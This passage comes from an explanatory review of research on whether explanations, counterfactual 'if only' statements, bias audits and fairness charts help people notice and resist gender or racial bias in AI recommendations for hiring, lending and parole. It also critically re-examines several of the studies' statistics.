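The correlation between fairness ratings and overrides does not solve this problem either. People who gave the AI the lowest fairness rating had overridden 52% of its recommendations, and those who gave it the highest had overridden 31%. But they overrode right and wrong answers alike. As in the résumé experiment, people rated fairness last, so disagreeing with the AI may have lowered their ratings, rather than a sense of unfairness leading them to disagree.

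### When people can see gender but the explanation leaves it out

The college profiles did not include gender, whereas the photographs in the hiring experiment showed it. The group that saw task-relevant words is a closer match to the hiring experiment because pronouns in the biographies revealed gender, but the highlighted words looked neutral.

These participants overrode the AI's mistakes slightly less often than people without explanations, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = .097). This is consistent with the hiring experiment, where explanations also had no clear effect on acceptance rates.

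Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that task-relevant explanations reinforced stereotypes, because the gaps between women and men widened. But people who saw these explanations mistook more teachers of both genders for professors, and the increase for women goes against the stereotype. Some of the change may reflect a greater readiness to call anyone a professor.

A newer experiment found a larger effect of neutral-looking information. For *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. They showed 83 people the profiles of eight candidates, which included race, gender, grades and test scores, along with the model's predictions, and asked whether each candidate would pass.

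One group saw little beyond the profile and the prediction. Another also saw the model's accuracy. The third saw all this plus three similar past candidates and charts comparing the candidate with others on each feature. All the information was correct, but none of it showed how the model worked. For example, the model's accuracy of 93.7%, though it sounds high, was lower than the 94.8% achieved by predicting that everyone would pass.

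People with the full display agreed with the model in 82.6% of cases, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. They also trusted the model more than the group with the least information did. In that group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender in their comments, a larger share than in either other group. The groups were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The full display also contained so many elements that the effect can't be attributed to any one of them.

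Chen and colleagues found that similar cases could reduce overreliance when people saw both the AI's predictions and the true outcomes. Correll and colleagues showed similar past candidates with only their true outcomes. Most Black men in the data had passed, so leaving out the predictions hid that the model would have failed them all.

An "if only" sentence about a Black man's grades would have been false here, as such sentences were in the hiring experiment. The charts in Correll and colleagues' experiment contained nothing false but still made the model look better than it was.

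### What carries over to "if only" explanations

*Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) notes that a counterfactual explains a decision rather than a score. An attribution chart shows a bar for gender for every applicant, even those whose result did not depend on gender, but a counterfactual that changes gender alone is valid only if the change reverses the decision.

Such cases can be rare, as they were in the name-swapping audit of GPT-3.5-turbo. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, trained a model on real data to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Changing a defendant's race reversed the prediction in only 23 of roughly 1,000 test cases.

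But counterfactual statements did affect fairness judgments when race decided the case. Each of 160 participants rated the fairness of six predictions, two of them from cases in which race was decisive in the original model. Some participants read counterfactual statements, such as that the software would have predicted no reoffending if Nolan had been "Caucasian". Others read a list of how strongly the model weighted each feature, or one of two other kinds of explanation. All groups tended to rate the race-dependent predictions as less fair than the others, but the difference was greater with counterfactuals than with the list of weights (p = .02).

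The effect depended on whether people thought it was fair to use race in predicting crime. About a third of participants thought it was fair or were neutral, and the sentence about Nolan did not trouble them. This finding is tentative because only about 40 people saw each kind of explanation, but it is consistent with the case of the loan participant who assumed that the AI had a good reason to discriminate.

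An "if only" sentence about gender would therefore likely help people notice bias, at least if they object to the use of gender. A sentence about an innocent-looking feature probably would not, which fits the low detection rate in the hiring experiment.

The effects on decisions are harder to apply to counterfactuals. Dodge and colleagues asked only for fairness ratings, and the loan experiment shows that these can be poor predictors of what people do. Some participants who rejected women in that experiment seem to have added up the bars, which they could not do with a counterfactual. The loan model also used nine features that participants never saw, so they could not tell whether an applicant would have been approved without the gender bar. With the counterfactual "If she had been a man, the AI would have expected her to repay on time", they would know, and her rejection might be harder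 to defend.

A counterfactual could even expose some proxies better than an attribution does. People who see a red bar next to "Bryn Mawr" can assume that Bryn Mawr is a bad college, but reading "If she had attended Kenyon College instead, the AI would have expected her to repay on time" may lead them to ask why Kenyon is so much better. The sentence about candidate B's education doesn't raise that kind of question, because managers already accept education as a reason.

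## Ways to make a biased pattern visible to the decision-maker

An "if only" explanation covers one decision, but a bias is often visible only across many. An AI that is equally likely to favour a man or a woman will recommend the man half the time, so one such recommendation doesn't show a bias. The chance that such an AI would favour the same gender in all 14 mixed-gender pairs, as the AI in Kuhl and Bush's experiment did, is 1 in 8,192. Participants saw all 14 recommendations, but these were spread over 20 screens, so they would have had to keep count.

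### Changing the protected attribute

The most direct check is to change the candidate's gender or race, run the system again and see whether the result changes. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, by Jay Barach, turns this into a tool for software that screens job applicants. The program gives each applicant the advantaged group's protected attributes, leaves everything else alone and calculates:

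shift = actual score − score with the advantaged group's attributes

One applicant in the test data scored 28.1, too low to advance. With a different gender, race and age group, the same applicant scored 66.3, which was high enough. The original score was about 38 points lower, and the tool flags the decision because the outcome changed.

The shift in score is worth reporting even when the result stays the same. Suppose a system deducts 3 points from every woman. A woman who misses the pass mark by 10 points would also have failed as a man, so a message that her gender made no difference to the result would be true but would hide the deduction. The result changes only in close cases. When Dodge and colleagues looked for predictions that depended on a defendant's race, the model's average confidence in them was 52%, barely better than a coin toss.

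Barach tested the tool on census data, where earning more than $50,000 stood in for advancing to the next stage of hiring, and on data about criminal defendants, where the favourable outcome was a low risk rating. The audited models were simple ones that Barach had trained to use the protected attributes, not commercial hiring systems.

| | Census data | Defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Cases tested | 14,653 | 1,584 |
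| Results that changed | 8.0% | 2.7% |
| Unfavourable results that became favourable | 0.90% | 2.65% |
| Disadvantaged group's rate of favourable results divided by the other group's | 0.078 (women) | 0.645 (Black defendants) |
| Same ratio after correcting every changed result | 0.449 | 0.703 |

In the census data, the model had held back only about one in nine of the people whose results changed. The others had advanced only because of their protected attributes. Correcting all of these results would cut the share of people who advance from 12.8% to about 6.6%, so an employer could make the ratio look much better mainly by rejecting more people.

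The tool's headline accuracy is also less impressive than it sounds. Barach reports that the size of the shift, as a way to identify changed results, rates 0.963 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But exactly which results changed can be read directly from the two scores used to calculate the shift. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts would find 55% of the people the model had held back, compared with 6% if reviewers selected cases by group. Reviewing only the rejections that changed would find all of them, and those make up just 0.9% of decisions.

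The tool also lists how much each protected attribute contributed. For the applicant above, it attributes 9.8 points to gender, 7.2 to age and 4.5 to race. The total of 21.5 points is little more than half of the actual shift, because the list comes from a simplified model of the scoring system. Barach leaves it to future work to test whether such explanations change reviewers' decisions.

### Bias that remains when only gender changes

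This check misses proxies, such as experience measured in unbroken years of work. In the earlier example, a woman with career breaks gets 6 for experience and a total score of 36, below the pass mark of 40. The formula does not include gender, so changing hers leaves the score at 36, a shift of zero. Barach's tool could treat experience as a protected feature too, but somebody would first have to recognise that it is a proxy.

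*Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) proposes modelling how a protected attribute affects the rest of a person's life. For this applicant, that means estimating what her record would have looked like if she had been a man. If that record had no career breaks and an 8 for experience, she would have scored 42 and passed, but with a 7 she would have scored 39 and still failed. The answer depends on assumptions about how gender affects careers, which nobody can check by querying the hiring system.

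Another approach is to collect the "if only" explanations and compare them between groups. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) describes PreCoF, a method that counts how often each feature changes in the counterfactuals for each group. Suppose experience appears in 60% of the explanations for rejected women and 25% of those for rejected men. No single explanation would look suspicious, but the difference would give a recruiter a reason to ask how the system measures experience. The difference would not prove bias, because the women who applied might have had less relevant experience.

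*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* sets a stricter standard, which for gender would be:

P(explanation | relevant features, woman) = P(explanation | relevant features, man)

In other words, women and men with the same relevant features should be equally likely to receive any given explanation. Whether a system passes this test depends heavily on which features count as relevant. If unbroken experience counts, the hiring system above passes, because a man with the same 6 for experience would get the same explanation.

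Employers can also test a whole system before recruiters use it. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which language models write neutral résumés and then versions that each add one signal, such as gender, age, disability or place of residence. The paper's example covers five jobs, 100 candidates and nine kinds of altered résumé. Most of the fairness measures stayed within the set limits, but two gave borderline results. One of these concerned the neutral résumés, so a warning from the test does not always mean bias. The test report is meant partly for executives and lawyers, and recruiters would learn about a bias only if those readers told them.

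### Fairness measures next to the recommendation

The parole experiment by Daish and colleagues tested what happens when decision-makers see a measure of bias with every recommendation. The participants were 12 Black men, 12 Black women, 12 white men and 12 white women, all from the United States. They saw each candidate's criminal record, personal details and photograph and decided whether to grant parole. Each participant made decisions without AI advice, with advice, and with advice and a bias chart, in varying order. A red line on the chart marked the size and direction of the AI's racial bias, and bars showed how much each feature contributed to it.

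The researchers made up both the AI and its bias. They made the recommendations right half the time, treated every group equally, and used a random-number generator to produce the charts. They also altered the candidates' data so that race and sex were unrelated to reoffending.

The table gives the averages. Each gap is the absolute difference between two groups' parole denial rates. The last row gives the calculated gap if participants had tossed a coin for every candidate.

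| | Alone | With AI | With AI and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Correct decisions | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 58.9% | 56.6% |
| Usability rating out of 100 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |
| Gap between Black and white candidates | 27.1 points | 18.8 points | 14.4 points |
| Gap between men and women | 22.9 points | 18.8 points | 11.7 points |
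| Gap expected from coin tosses | 27.3 points | 19.6 points | 14.0 points |

The shrinking gaps are the basis for Daish and colleagues' conclusion that the charts made decisions fairer. But the racial gaps are almost exactly what coin tosses would produce. Someone who judges four Black and four white candidates might deny parole to three of one group and two of the other by chance, which already counts as a gap of 25 points. With n candidates per group, the expected gap is

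(2n choose n) / 4ⁿ

This is 70/256, or 27.3%, for n = 4, and it shrinks as n grows. Participants made four times as many decisions with the charts as they did alone, so their gaps would have shrunk even if the charts had no effect. Daish and colleagues report a simulation in which the unequal numbers made no significant difference, but that result is hard to reconcile with this calculation. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that the charts improved fairness. Giving people the same number of decisions in each condition would show whether they do.

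The evidence that charts made denials more accurate is also weak. The share of denials that were correct rose from 45% when people decided alone to 63% with charts. But half the candidates were reoffenders and people deciding alone were right 60% of the time, so more than half of all their denials must have been correct. The 45% probably reflects how the researchers averaged the scores of people who denied parole to few candidates or none.

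The researchers measured automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's advice, as the average rate at which people agreed with the AI. This rate fell by only about two points when people saw the charts, which was not significant (p = .305). However, half the charts showed a large bias and half a small one. People may have followed the AI less after seeing a large bias and more after seeing a small one, and this difference would not show in the overall average.

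The charts also significantly lowered the usability rating, and when asked which group the AI was treating unfairly, participants were right only 60% of the time. In the loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues, where people read about the bias once rather than with every recommendation, the disclosures mostly undid harm that the explanations had caused.

A running count would be simpler than a chart. A hiring system could display, for example, "The AI has recommended the man in 14 of 14 pairs." This would have exposed the AI's bias in Kuhl and Bush's experiment. In real hiring, the count could also be lopsided because the men who applied were better qualified, so it should include only pairs with similar qualifications.

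### Choosing the criteria first

Employers can also make biased choices harder to excuse by having managers decide which criteria matter most before they see any candidates. This prevented discrimination in one of Uhlmann and Cohen's experiments. If an AI is involved, managers would also have to decide before they see its advice. A manager who has already put experience first cannot easily accept Anna's education score as a reason to choose Ben.

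As of December 2026, nobody appears to have tested this with biased AI recommendations. It may work less well than it did without AI, because a manager can commit to sensible criteria and still assume that the AI has applied them better. The criteria can also contain a proxy for gender. A manager who commits to requiring unbroken experience will reject the woman with career breaks even without a biased recommendation.

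### People who prefer not to know

A measure of bias helps only if people look at it, and they may have reasons not to. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers whose choices could determine real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. They considered two unemployed borrowers, one rated low-risk by an AI and the other high-risk. Participants could follow the AI and favour the low-risk borrower or treat the two equally.

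Before deciding, many participants in one study could choose whether to see the AI's prediction and whether to see an explanation of it. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% looked at the prediction but only about 45% at the explanation. The explanations used SHAP attributions rather than "if only" sentences and could show the effect of race and gender, according to the study's plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025).

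Some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others received $1.00 if the loan was repaid. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, reports that the repayment bonus made people more likely to look at the prediction but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. About half of all participants skipped the explanation, so most of those who skipped it would probably have done so without the repayment bonus, perhaps because they were not interested or wanted to save time.

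The extra avoidance seems to be about discrimination. It was strongest when participants knew that the explanation could reveal the use of race and gender. The difference between the two bonus groups almost disappeared when Chan replaced these with an arbitrary detail, which was planned to be whether a borrower's phone number was odd or even. If people paid for repayment had skipped explanations only because they found them a waste of time, they should have skipped the ones about the arbitrary detail just as often.

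People had something to lose by looking at explanations of a borrower's predicted risk. Explanations showing that race and gender had raised the prediction made them 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the borrowers equally. Altiorem gives this as a 40.6% increase, which implies a rise from about 18% to 26%. Even with the explanations, roughly three quarters of people didn't choose equal treatment.

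Other participants disapproved of avoidance. They could reduce the bonuses of people who had a stake in repayment and had accepted a biased recommendation, and they took away 13.3% of those people's earnings on average. Penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender mattered.

Chan's results may not apply fully to hiring. In the loan experiment, following the biased AI was the most profitable choice, so people with a repayment bonus had a financial reason not to learn about the bias. A recruiter whose AI passes over better candidates because of their gender has a reason to find out, at least if the recruiter's pay depends on how well the new employee does.

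People also skip explanations because they underestimate their value. In a second experiment, an AI had rated a loan as high-risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment. Participants stated how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then found out that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because it could now reveal that the AI had misjudged the gap. Yet the amount participants would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan guided them through the reasoning. A recruiter who knows why a woman took a career break could make the same mistake and see no need to ask how the AI had treated the break.

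An employer could display the measure of bias automatically, as Daish and colleagues did, but people can still ignore or misread it. The employer could also have someone else check for the pattern across many decisions, ideally a person whose pay does not depend on the outcome and who has the authority to stop the system.
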